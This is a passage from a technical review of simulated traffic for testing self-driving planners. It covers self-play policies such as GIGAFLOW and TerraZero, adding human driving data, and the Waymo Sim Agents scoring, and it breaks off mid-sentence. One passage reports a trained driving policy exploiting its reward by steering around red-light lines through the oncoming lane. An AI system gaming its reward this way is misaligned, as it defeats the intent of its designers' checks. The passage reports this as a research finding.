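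GIGAFLOW applied this method at a very large scale. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used no recordings of human driving and scripted no scenarios. The reward, which they call minimalistic, has nine parts. Drivers gain reward for reaching goals, keeping to their lane and making progress. They lose it for collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable acceleration, reversing and crossing a stop line at a red light, and they lose a small amount for every time step in which they are moving.

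These motives are hand-chosen, much like the four that Albaba and Yildiz used. The level-k method also needed a hand-written level-0 driver, but self-play does not. GIGAFLOW's motives don't include giving way or keeping a distance from the car ahead, so any such behavior has to develop in training.

The designers also decided which kinds of road user to simulate. Vehicles range from 0.8 to 7 m long, with the smallest about the size of a pedestrian, and they differ in top speed, acceleration and steering response. Braking never exceeds 5 m/s². Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. The designers exclude these drivers' data from training so that the policy learns to cope with such mistakes without learning to make them.

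Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds in training. Because later rewards count for less, a driver facing a long red light might do better to run it and accept the penalty. They found that the trained policy also waited at much longer red lights.

Nobody measured how many real drivers resemble each of these simulated drivers. The designers chose the range of driving styles, just as Bouton and colleagues chose the cooperation levels in their traffic.

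### 1.6 billion kilometres

GIGAFLOW runs 38,400 simulated worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of under $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000. The roads are distorted versions of eight synthetic maps. The network has six million parameters, half for choosing actions and half for estimating future reward.

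Most of this driving is uneventful. The algorithm estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected and discards the roughly 80% of the data where the difference is negligible, as Feng and colleagues did with non-critical steps.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tracked how merging developed in a test where an obstruction forces several highway lanes into one. The same policy drove all the cars.

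| Steps of experience | Behaviour at the obstruction |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | Cars avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 billion | Some cars merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | Cars from the left lane sometimes merge |
| 100 billion | All cars get through reliably, without incidents |

Bouton and colleagues trained their 2019 merging policy for three million steps. The comparison with GIGAFLOW is rough, since GIGAFLOW also had to learn to steer and navigate, but a much shorter experiment would have missed the skill.

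They then tested one policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of them: the CARLA driving simulator, nuPlan, and Waymax, which uses Waymo's recordings. The policy beat the best earlier result on each, including results from systems built for that benchmark. On val14, a standard set of nuPlan scenes, it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed, a strong hand-written planner.

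The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. By the developers' analysis, nine were unavoidable because of sensor noise or impossible starting positions, four involved pedestrians walking into the car, and two followed other drivers' traffic light violations. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the developers considered five avoidable and the policy's fault.

The paper describes these tests as driving among human drivers, which is an overstatement. The scenes come from recordings, but versions of the IDM control the surrounding cars in both nuPlan and Waymax. In Waymax, those cars also follow the recorded drivers' paths. The results are good evidence that a self-play policy can drive among cars unlike itself, but weaker evidence of how people would respond to it.

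The best-known figure comes from a separate test in which the policy drove every car and averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But for this test the developers reduced the random disturbances, let the cars choose actions more often and gave every driver weights that put safety first. All the cars also shared the same habits, so they could avoid crashing into each other for years even if those habits would confuse a human driver.

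### TerraZero and hand-written company

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor from the company Applied Intuition. It also trains without human demonstrations, but its road layouts come from real maps and it includes more kinds of obstacles: crashed cars, construction zones, parked buses and jaywalkers. Some of the moving cars follow the IDM, and others use a planner like PDM-Closed.

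Besides adding variety, these hand-written drivers force the policy to cope without habits that work only among copies of itself. A policy can develop such habits when it trains only against those copies. The remedy makes sense, but it also brings back the hand-written rules for driver behavior that self-play was supposed to make unnecessary.

TerraZero scored 94.2 on val14, slightly above GIGAFLOW. On InterPlan, which adds accidents, roadworks and other rare difficulties to nuPlan scenes, it scored 70.9, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier planner and 42 for PDM-Closed. Wu and colleagues attribute this result to training scenes that resemble the test's difficulties, not to the size of the network. On a larger version of InterPlan, the policy scored above 90 for avoiding collisions, but its lowest score was 67.1 for progress along its route, so it fails to make progress more often than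 it collides.

A high score on these tests isn't the same as driving like a person. A car that replays the recorded human's path scores only 82.1 on val14, partly because it cannot react when the simulated traffic departs from the recording.

TerraZero's transfer tests suggest that the exact roads used in training matter little. Training on five synthetic towns gave an average realism score of 0.720, nearly the same as the 0.731 from training on hundreds of thousands of Waymo scenes. A policy trained only on American roads also drove about as realistically in Singapore, where people drive on the left, as one whose training maps included Singapore. It had learned to follow the direction of its lane, so it could get the convention of driving on the left from the map. Maps do not show other conventions, such as who should go first when two drivers want the same gap.

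Self-play drivers also have unusually good information about the road. *Pictura* (2026), which describes a system for self-play from a driver's viewpoint, points out that GIGAFLOW's drivers receive an exact description of their surroundings that on-board sensors can rarely supply. GIGAFLOW adds some noise and limits each driver to the 20 nearest road users in training, but a truck does not block a driver's view of a car behind it. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains its policies on simplified images instead. This may eventually produce simulated drivers who overlook things for the same reasons people do.

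### Two conventions for one merge

Self-play became famous in games such as Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss and a strategy that no opponent can exploit is good against anyone. But drivers share some interests, because both lose in a collision, and their success depends on compatible expectations. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that self-play can produce effective but "alien" conventions. They cite Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which self-play programs develop private conventions that work poorly with human partners.

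The merge shows how this can happen. The table takes the invented rewards from earlier examples and adds invented rewards for the driver behind. Each cell lists the ego vehicle's reward first, then the other driver's.

| | Driver behind makes room | Driver behind closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle moves over | 1, 0.5 | −1, −1 |
| Ego vehicle waits | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1 |

The ego vehicle can move over while the driver behind makes room, or it can wait while the driver behind closes the gap. Both conventions are stable because neither driver can gain by changing behavior alone, and both have the same total reward of 1.5.

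If both drivers start by choosing at random, moving over and closing the gap each bring an average reward of 0, while the cautious choices bring 0.5, so both drivers become more cautious. Moving over becomes the better choice once fewer than a quarter of drivers behind close the gap, and closing the gap becomes the better choice once fewer than a quarter of ego vehicles move over.

If the drivers behind become cautious slightly faster, they reach their threshold first. Ego vehicles then learn to move over, which makes closing the gap even less attractive to the drivers behind, who end up always making room. If the ego vehicles become cautious faster, they end up always waiting. A small chance difference early in training can decide who has priority, and more training strengthens the result.

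A policy that has learned the first convention may meet people who follow the second. It moves over, they close the gap, and each acts as if the other will give way. Training with varied driving styles should help, because a policy that meets both kinds of driver has to respond to what the other car does. But GIGAFLOW's network has no memory and receives the other cars' speeds without their accelerations, so it cannot distinguish a driver who has just slowed from 25 m/s to 24.8 m/s from one who has been driving at 24.8 m/s all along.

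### What broke in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues wanted a policy for a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained on a detailed map with 436 km of the city's lanes. They based their reward on GIGAFLOW's and set no penalty for crossing a stop line without stopping, since most of these lines in Tartu mean "give way".

They then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car approaching from a side road with such a line. Copies of the policy drove both cars, which would have collided if both had kept their speed. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the car that should have waited. Hiding the lines from the policy changed only one encounter.

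The copies had evidently found a workable way to decide who goes first that depended almost not at all on the line. A person on Tartu's main road would expect the side-road car to wait. The policy responds to speeds and positions, so it might still detect in time that this person was not slowing down. The test cannot show how often that would work, because it used copies on both sides.

Pedestrians fared somewhat better, although the reward did not include giving way to them. The policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, steered behind them in 71%, and drove across in front of them in 15%.

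Other failures show how much the policy relied on other drivers to cooperate. In CARLA, it sometimes pulled out to pass a car while another was coming towards it. The policy's car and the oncoming car braked in time, but neither did anything to resolve the standoff. In 11% of the Waymax failures that the researchers reviewed, the policy moved into another car's lane and that car hit it from the side or behind. Copies of the policy might have made room, but the IDM cars in Waymax keep to fixed paths. Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on other vehicles to cooperate among the likely reasons for the poor results.

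The policy also exploited its reward. A red light in their simulator is a coloured line across the approaching lane, and some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed in CARLA. Most of the others occurred because the two simulators use different rules for when a car has entered the junction.

It is unclear how many of these faults are inherent in self-play. The network that Sisask and colleagues analysed in most detail scored 29 on CARLA's standard test routes, where GIGAFLOW scored 93. It had about a tenth of GIGAFLOW's parameters and 57 years of driving experience, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500. GIGAFLOW rarely ran red lights even though, as far as they could tell, its reward was very similar. More training may therefore cure some of these faults, but it seems less likely to teach a policy the meaning of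 a line that never affects its reward.

### Half an hour of human driving

Designers can respond by adding rewards until the drivers behave acceptably. Cornelisse and colleagues cite GIGAFLOW and *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues, 2026) as examples. They object that this approach takes a lot of work and that it is often unclear which reward will produce a given human habit. Sisask and colleagues had the same difficulty because they could not find a general rule for deciding whether a car had given way.

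Cornelisse and colleagues instead kept the reward very simple and added a small amount of human driving. A car earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They first trained a network $\tau$ by behaviour cloning on recordings from Waymo. They then froze it and trained the self-play policy $\pi_\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_o\Big[\sum_u \tau(u\mid o)\log\frac{\tau(u\mid o)}{\pi_\theta(u\mid o)}\Big].$$

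The first term is the usual reinforcement learning loss. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the cloned network, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

For example, suppose the cloned network predicts that a driver behind a merging car makes room 90% of the time. A policy that also makes room 90% of the time receives no penalty. The penalty is 0.37 for a policy that makes room 99.9% of the time, and about the same for one that does so half the time. The penalty therefore discourages policies from being much more or much less obliging than people. It also applies in situations that the policy reaches during self-play but the recordings do not contain, although the cloned network's predictions there may be poor.

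The policies trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The researchers then tested them on 10,000 new scenes, both in replayed human traffic and among copies of the same policy. "At fault" excludes collisions such as a replayed car hitting the ego vehicle from behind.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions, replay | All collisions, replay | Off the road, replay | Collisions among copies |
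|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 52 days (SMART, no self-play) | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

Adding half an hour of recorded human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The remaining collisions were also milder. Without human data, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed a car's speed by more than 15 mph (6.7 m/s), compared with 2.0% for the policy with the lowest at-fault rate. With only ten minutes of recordings, at-fault collisions fell but total collisions rose. However, the policies trained with human data left the road about twice as often as the one trained without it.

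Speed changed the most. Cars trained without human data reached their goals in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for cars trained with it. Later rewards count for less, so a self-play driver gains by hurrying whenever it safely can. The penalty partly corrected this, and the cars left longer gaps, cut in less and gave way more at junctions.

Replayed cars never make room, so the lower collision rate is good evidence that the policies depend less on other drivers making room for them. It does not show whether people would understand the policies' behaviour or how they would respond to it, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how the policies would perform among real drivers. On the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

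The half-hour figure also omits some human information. The starting positions and destinations in every training scene came from Waymo's recordings, even for the policy without human data. GIGAFLOW and TerraZero randomized them.

An earlier method uses far more data. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards self-play drivers for acting in ways that a large model trained on human driving considers likely. Wu and colleagues compared its realism with that of TerraZero and of plain self-play, separately for vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists:

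| Method | Vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0.710 | 0.648 |
| TerraZero | 0.740 | 0.688 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.729 |

For vehicles, TerraZero's varied drivers and hand-written traffic did almost as well as human data, but human data had a clear advantage for pedestrians and cyclists. This may be because lanes determine much of what a car does, while a pedestrian is freer to behave in ways that a designer would not think to reward.

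### The driver behind, trained by self-play

The Tartu rewards and controls suggest what a self-play driver would learn to do in the running example, where it is 40 m behind the ego vehicle and 5 m/s faster. The driver gains by reaching waypoints sooner and loses reward for accelerating or braking harder than 3 m/s², but the reward has no term for keeping a gap.

The hardest braking available below that limit is 2.67 m/s², which removes the 5 m/s difference in speed within 4.7 m. This driver could hold 25 m/s for about seven seconds and start to brake only when the gap is 4.7 m. That would be the best response to an ego vehicle that never slows down. Cars that sometimes brake without warning, as in GIGAFLOW, give the driver a reason to stay further back. The gap then depends on how often the designers make such cars brake.

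Most people would slow down earlier, because driving a few metres behind another car at highway speed is frightening. They also take time to react, and with a one-second delay, a gap of 4.7 m would be too short to avoid a collision. An ego vehicle trained among self-play drivers would learn that a car approaching at full speed is about to brake, but on a real road its driver might be looking at a phone and fail to brake.

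The chance that the driver behind refuses to make room also depends on the training set-up. If the copies settle on one convention, the chance may be close to 0 or close to 1. If their styles vary, it depends partly on how many drivers the designers made indifferent to collisions. Adding human data moves it towards the cloned network's estimate, but half an hour of recordings is only about 200 nine-second scenes, which may include few merges or none.

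GIGAFLOW's drivers had little practice at this speed. Its formula for top speeds lets only a quarter of them reach 25 m/s (90 km/h), and cars averaged about 19 km/h over all of training. The drivers merged an enormous number of times, but mostly in slow city traffic and always with one another.

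## How closely each kind of traffic matches human driving

Developers of hand-written, recorded and self-play traffic all call their traffic realistic, but they don't all measure realism the same way. Those who learn driver models from recordings mostly use the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition that measures how probable a recorded scene is under a model. Traffic engineers compare totals, such as the number of cars a road carries per hour. A model can do well on either measure and still respond wrongly when the ego vehicle does something unusual.

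### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) call simulated drivers that match the full distribution of human behaviour realistic. They consider replayed cars far too aggressive and IDM cars too accommodating. They also reject the collision rate as a measure of realism, because a model can avoid every collision by never moving.

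Matching a distribution is hard to test because each recorded scene has only one outcome. People might have done many other things in the same situation. A model, however, can produce as many outcomes as the tester wants, so the challenge checks whether the real outcome is a likely one among them:

1. The model receives a map and one second of recorded motion for up to 128 road users.
2. It generates the next eight seconds 32 times, in steps of a tenth of a second.
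3. For each road user, the scoring program measures ten features of these 32 continuations, such as speed and distance to the road's edge.
4. It turns each feature into a histogram and looks up the probability of what the real road user did.
5. It averages the results over road users and scenes, then adds up the ten features using fixed weights.

Pei and colleagues list the weights for 2025. The last column gives the scores of their own model, SMART-R1, a fine-tuned version of SMART.

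| Feature | Weight | SMART-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Turning speed | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Turning acceleration | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Collision | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Distance to nearest road user | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Time to collision at constant speed | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Leaving the road | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Running a red light | 0.05 | 0.98 |

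The first four features make up the kinematic score, the next three the interaction score and the last three the map score.

### Scoring one driver's speed

In the merge, the ego vehicle has just moved over at 20 m/s, 40 m ahead of a driver going 25 m/s. Suppose the real driver braked at a steady 0.31 m/s², slowing to 22.5 m/s over eight seconds. A histogram of the driver's speed with 1 m/s bins would show 40% of the time between 24 and 25 m/s, 40% between 23 and 24, and 20% between 22 and 23.

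The model's 32 continuations contain 2,560 speeds for this driver. Suppose 40% of them fall in the first of these bins, 30% in the second and 10% in the third. The program averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the real driver's time steps and converts the result back:

$$\exp\big(0.4\ln 0.4+0.4\ln 0.3+0.2\ln 0.1\big)=0.27.$$

A model that brakes far too hard, as the IDM does here, might have only 5% of its speeds in each bin and so score 0.05. A perfect copy of the real driver would score only 0.35, because its speeds are also spread over three bins.

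Speed has a weight of 0.05, so the hard braking lowers this driver's total by only 0.011. If ten road users count towards the scene's score, that score falls by about 0.001. The hard braking would affect some other features too, but none has a weight above 0.10. If the model instead made this driver crash in two of the 32 continuations, the collision score would fall from 1 to 0.94 and the driver's total by 0.016. A 6% chance of a crash therefore lowers the total more than the speed error from a badly wrong reaction does.

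The order of events hardly affects the speed score, because the program pools all the time steps. Montali and colleagues chose this so that a model could earn credit for the right behaviour at a slightly different moment. But a driver who immediately slowed to 22.5 m/s and then gradually sped up to 25 m/s would have almost the same speed histogram as the real driver. After eight seconds both would be about 10 m behind the ego vehicle, one closing at 2.5 m/s and the other at 5 m/s. Their acceleration scores would differ, but the weight of that score is also only 0.05.

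### Who scores highest

SMART-R1 scored 0.7858 and led the 2025 leaderboard when Pei and colleagues submitted it. The eight published models they compare score between 0.7814 and 0.7858, and SMART scores lowest. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, Liang (2025) converted Waymo's scenes into SUMO road networks and scored SUMO's hand-written drivers under the 2024 rules. The constant-velocity scores in the table come from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). That paper lists them beside the 2024 scores of TrafficBots, an older learned model, so they probably follow the 2024 rules too.

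| Model | Kinematic | Interaction | Map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.2253 | 0.4327 | 0.4535 | 0.3985 |
| SUMO | 0.3294 | 0.7153 | 0.7585 | 0.6532 |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 0.4304 | 0.7114 | 0.8360 | 0.6988 |
| SMART | 0.4445 | 0.8053 | 0.8571 | 0.7511 |

Liang points out that SUMO reaches 87% of SMART's score with fewer than 100 adjustable numbers, while SMART has about eight million. That percentage makes SUMO look closer to SMART than it is, because cars that never turn or brake already reach 53%. SUMO closes about 72% of the gap between that baseline and SMART, which is still a lot for a few old rules.

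Some of the remaining gap has little to do with how SUMO's drivers behave. SUMO's road networks had no driveways or parking lots, so Liang kept cars there stationary or moved them at a constant velocity. Liang also had to guess every driver's route. On average, the best of SUMO's 32 continuations was 5.8 m from the recorded positions, compared with 1.5 m for SMART. A few wrong guesses about turns could account for much of that.

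SUMO did better when Liang extended the simulations to 60 seconds. Its collision rate was 0.47%, close to SMART's 0.35%, and its cars left the road less often (0.73% against 2.06%). TrafficBots had a collision rate of 25%. Despite its low average collision rate, SMART made some serious mistakes. At one large junction, its left-turning cars failed to give way to oncoming traffic and several collided.

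Self-play has lower realism scores than SMART. Cornelisse and colleagues report about 0.68 for self-play without human data, 0.725 with a little human data, and 0.755 for SMART. In their driving test among replayed cars, however, the self-play policy with half an hour of human data reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in 97% of drives, compared with 65% for SMART.

### When better driving lowers the score

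Daphne Cornelisse, the first author of that self-play study, also examined the score itself in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, starting with scenes in which nobody collided or left the road. A perfect copy of the recorded traffic scored 0.82 and random motion scored 0.45, so much of the scale from 0 to 1 goes unused. Adding one collision to each of the 32 copies cut the score to 0.57, removing the full weight given to collisions. But adding a collision at every time step of a single copy barely changed the score, because the program checks only whether each copy contains a collision.

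The recordings contain errors too. In 5,000 of Waymo's scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse argues that the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, since the recordings show ordinary driving. A hypothetical driver that copied people exactly but never collided or left the road scored 0.72 and would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. This may explain part of the gap between self-play and SMART.

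Montali and colleagues keep collisions in the score because distracted drivers exist, and a poor planner ought to collide with some of them. If developers removed every collision from their traffic, they would also remove the drivers the ego vehicle most needs to practise with. The argument is sound, but it depends on recordings that contain real collisions, and Montali and colleagues accept that Waymo's contain few.

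Fine-tuning a model to raise this score can also train it to fit the score's errors. When Ahmadi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of SMART trained for only one pass through the data, the score rose by 0.0135, more than three times the gain for a fully trained version. Gains near the top of the leaderboard are much smaller, and could reflect either more humanlike driving or a closer fit to the labelling errors.

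### Flow, headways and lane changes

Traffic engineers want to know whether a simulated road carries as much traffic as a real one. They plot flow, the number of cars that pass a point each hour, against density, the number of cars per kilometre. For the IDM, a short calculation gives this curve. When every car drives at the same steady speed $v$, the acceleration is zero and the formula fixes the gap:

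$$s=\frac{s_0+vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^4}}.$$

With the parameters from the merge ($s_0$ = 2 m, $T$ = 1.5 s, $v_0$ = 30 m/s) and cars 5 m long, one lane carries:

| Speed | Cars per km | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 17 | 1,500 |
| 20 m/s | 25 | 1,770 |
| 15 m/s | 33 | 1,780 |
| 10 m/s | 45 | 1,630 |
| 5 m/s | 69 | 1,240 |

Flow rises as the road fills, reaches a peak and then falls, much as it does on real motorways. If the real peak is higher, an engineer can shorten the time gap $T$. Reducing it from 1.5 to 1.2 s raises the flow at 20 m/s to about 2,120 cars an hour and cuts the average headway, the time between one car and the next, from 2.0 to 1.7 s. To match the spread of headways as well, the engineer has to give drivers different time gaps.

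Simple rules can do well on such measures because they have only a few totals to match, and each total depends on a parameter that the engineer can adjust. But a good fit is little evidence of how realistic individual reactions are. With $T$ at 1.2 s, the driver behind the merging car would still brake at 3.6 m/s², more than eleven times as hard as necessary.

Lane-change rates have the same weakness. *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (2023), a review, lists the average number of lane changes among the measures researchers use. A modeller could adjust MOBIL's threshold until this average is right and still miss the extra lane changes that Srinivasan and colleagues found near merging cars.

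Learned models have not yet been shown to pass this kind of test. Jams take minutes to form, but the challenge's simulations last eight seconds, so a high score is no evidence that a model would reproduce the stop-and-go waves that Treiber and colleagues obtained from the IDM.

### A different driver in the ego vehicle

Entrants in the challenge must simulate the ego vehicle as well as the other road users, and according to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, the ego vehicle is scored on the same imitation measures. The other simulated drivers therefore share the road with an ego vehicle that is meant to drive like a person, whereas a policy early in its training drives nothing like one. The rules require entrants to keep the ego vehicle's decisions separate from everyone else's, so that a developer could later put a different driver in it. Montali and colleagues planned to test entries this way,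 with planners that the entrants had not seen, but entrants still run all the simulations themselves.

*SimNet* made an early version of this swap by placing a stationary car in front of a moving one and counting collisions. *AutoWorld* (2026) puts an outside planner in control of the ego vehicle and compares its own learned traffic model with another, Nexus. With a rule-based planner, the collision rate between the ego vehicle and other road users was 10.5% in AutoWorld's traffic and 34.5% in Nexus's. With a learned planner, the rates were 13.1% and 38.3%. AutoWorld's score for physically plausible motion fell from 94.9 when it controlled every car to 89.4 and 88.1 with the outside planners.

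Counting every collision against the simulated traffic can be unfair, since the ego vehicle may have caused some of them. Zhang and colleagues' *ReactSim-Bench* therefore counts a collision with the ego vehicle only if the other car's position and heading show it to be at fault. It also checks for near misses, driving against traffic and impossible accelerations. But needlessly hard braking can still pass these checks, and drivers who always make room should do especially well, even though Montali and colleagues find this to be a fault in the IDM.

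Testing whether traffic behaves like human drivers requires knowing what a person would have done in a changed situation, which a recording cannot show. The benchmark in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) reruns the same scene in the CARLA simulator with the ego vehicle accelerating, slowing or stopping. The other road users repeat their earlier motion exactly, so the benchmark shows correctly how the view of the road would change, but not how people would react.

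### Comparing models with people

In a driving simulator, researchers can put many people in the same dangerous situation. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, used such data to test a hand-built model of how people avoid crashes. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that explains behaviour as an effort to minimise surprise. The modelled driver works in four steps:

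1. **Perceive.** The driver judges distance and speed from how large the other car looks and how fast its image grows, and doesn't notice growth below a threshold. In the merge, the image of a car 1.8 m wide would grow by 0.0056 radians per second at 40 m, but by only a quarter of that at 80 m.
2. **Predict.** The driver imagines many possible paths for the other car. At first these mostly follow traffic norms, but the driver considers more dangerous paths once the other car breaks a norm.
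3. **Accumulate surprise.** While the current plan looks bad, evidence against it builds up. The driver makes a new plan only when the evidence reaches a threshold.
4. **Choose.** The driver compares a limited number of plans by their risk of collision, loss of speed, position in the lane, effort and safety margin. Moving a foot between pedals takes 0.2 s.

In one run, the driver was following another car at 15 m/s and took 1.4 s to begin slowing down after that car braked hard. An IDM driver would have responded in the next time step.

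Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit two situations, a car ahead that brakes and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on a car that fails to give way at an intersection. The human data came from 21 or 22 people in each of three versions of the oncoming-car test and 26 in each of two versions of the intersection test. The researchers report that the model closely reproduced when people reacted and which manoeuvre they chose.

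The model also made some of the same mistakes as people. When the oncoming car headed straight for them, most people crashed, and so did the model in 82% of runs. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans reduced its crash rate to 52%. But when the oncoming car entered only part of the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

*Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020) describes an earlier, much simpler model designed by hand. It calculates perceived risk by multiplying the driver's belief that something will happen by how bad it would be, and the driver keeps this risk below a threshold. The model's predictions agreed with published findings on human driving in seven situations, including car-following and overtaking.

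These comparisons are the best evidence for the expert-knowledge approach, because they cover emergencies, which are rare in recordings. But in the active inference study, the other car did not react to the driver. In a merge, both drivers can react, and each may wait to see what the other does.

Waymo (2026) compares its self-driving cars' ability to avoid crashes with that of a model of this kind, called ReD (Reference Driver). So the company behind the best-known statistical test of realism uses a theory of human cognition to decide how a person should handle an emergency. However, ReD represents a careful and competent driver, like the reference drivers in UN Regulation 157, so traffic made up entirely of such drivers would leave out careless ones. Waymo suggests that the approach could be extended to ordinary interactions between road users, and has released the research code for non-commercial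 use.

### An experiment with randomised merges

The statistical approach has the better evidence of matching human driving over a few seconds in ordinary conditions. Hand-written models have produced realistic jams, stable traffic over a full minute and, in a few emergencies, reactions close to those of people. The evidence that self-play is realistic is weaker, because its developers have mostly tested it among replayed or rule-driven cars. None of these studies compares SMART, the IDM and a self-play driver with a person in the same unfamiliar situation.

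Randomised merges in linked driving simulators would make that possible. Researchers could put each model through the same merges as the human drivers and score it much as the challenge does, by the probability it assigned to when and how hard each driver braked and whether they closed the gap.

The experiment would need many people, because 26 drivers would leave about as much uncertainty as the 20 recorded merges did. If 10 out of 100 drivers closed the gap, the 95% confidence interval would run from 5% to 18%, which is enough to favour moving over. Each person may also provide only one useful response. Schumann and colleagues used only the first encounters from the intersection study, because people's reactions changed once they began to expect trouble. Testing ten combinations of gap and speed would therefore take about 1,000 people.

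It takes much less work to keep the planner the same and change the traffic around it, as *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) does with IDM, SMART and self-play drivers. Comparing the planner's scores can show how much the choice of traffic matters, even if we don't know which drivers are most like people.

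## What changes when the traffic model is swapped

Researchers have swapped one kind of simulated traffic for another in both training and tests. Swaps in training clearly change what policies learn. Swaps in tests change the ranking of planners less than some papers suggest, except in hard scenes, where two experiments with learned traffic contradict each other.

### Training in one traffic, testing in another

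Lin and colleagues trained merging policies among identical IDM drivers (fixed rules), among varied IDM drivers (randomised rules), and in LimSim, then tested each policy in all three kinds of traffic. In LimSim, cars within 50 m of the ego vehicle plan a new five-second path every half second. Each car generates many smooth paths and picks the one with the lowest total penalty for jerky motion, collision risk, and distance from the desired speed and lane position.

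LimSim belongs with the models whose drivers have hand-chosen motives, because people wrote its cost function. Lin and colleagues call its traffic "high-fidelity" and cite a finding that its statistics resemble those of a recorded dataset, but no policy in this experiment was trained or tested with recorded drivers. The table gives the share of 1,000 test runs without a collision.

| Tested in | Trained in fixed rules | Trained in LimSim | Trained in randomised rules |
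|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 98.5% | 76.4% | 91.6% |
| LimSim | 95.2% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Randomised rules | 56.0% | 66.7% | 99.3% |

Training in more elaborate traffic did not produce a better policy. A policy trained among fixed-rule cars lost only 3 percentage points when tested in LimSim, while a policy trained in LimSim lost 21 points when tested among fixed-rule cars. Lin and colleagues conclude that LimSim is more useful for testing than for training. In LimSim, the policy trained among randomised cars did about as well as the policy trained there. They differed by 7 runs in 1,000, which could easily be chance.

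In LimSim's traffic, the policy from randomised training had the fewest collisions of the three but also the lowest average reward. The reward includes penalties for jerky acceleration, stopping, sitting off-centre in a gap and making the following car brake, so this policy must have incurred more of these penalties, which collision counts don't measure.

A similar experiment on a two-lane freeway shows that a test in normal traffic can miss the problem with training among identical drivers. At normal density, the fixed-rule policy avoided collisions in 98.9% of runs in LimSim. When the researchers let cars enter about 40% more often, that fell to 66.5%, while the policy from randomised training stayed at 99.9%.

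The simulated cars in the merge had top speeds of about 30 km/h. Lin and colleagues report only one policy for each kind of training. One unlucky training run might explain the smaller differences, but the gap between 56% and 99% is too wide for that.

### Eight kinds of traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tries a much wider range of drivers in a benchmark called BehaviorBench. The benchmark uses two sets of 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings. One is a random sample, and the other contains the scenes that, of all the recorded scenes, scored highest on how much the drivers had to deal with one another. Crossing paths make up 30% of the score, time spent less than three seconds from a collision 20%, and acceleration and steering near other cars 15% each. The rest comes from the number of nearby road users and the distance to the destination. The formula halves the score if the ego vehicle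 can reach its destination without a turn or a lane change.

The planner under test drives the ego vehicle, and one of eight traffic models drives the other cars:

- the IDM
- a small version of SMART, the learned model that picks movement tokens
- log replay
- a self-play policy with a simple reward for arriving, avoiding collisions and staying on the road
- a second self-play policy with adjustable reward weights, like GIGAFLOW's, in four versions: aggressive, normal, cautious and a mixture of all three

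Among the adjustable drivers, aggressive ones lose reward only above 45 m/s or when a collision is less than a second away, while cautious ones lose it above 10 m/s or within eight seconds of a collision. In one scene, a cautious car waiting at a junction reversed to make room for an aggressive car turning across its path.

The score for a scene is

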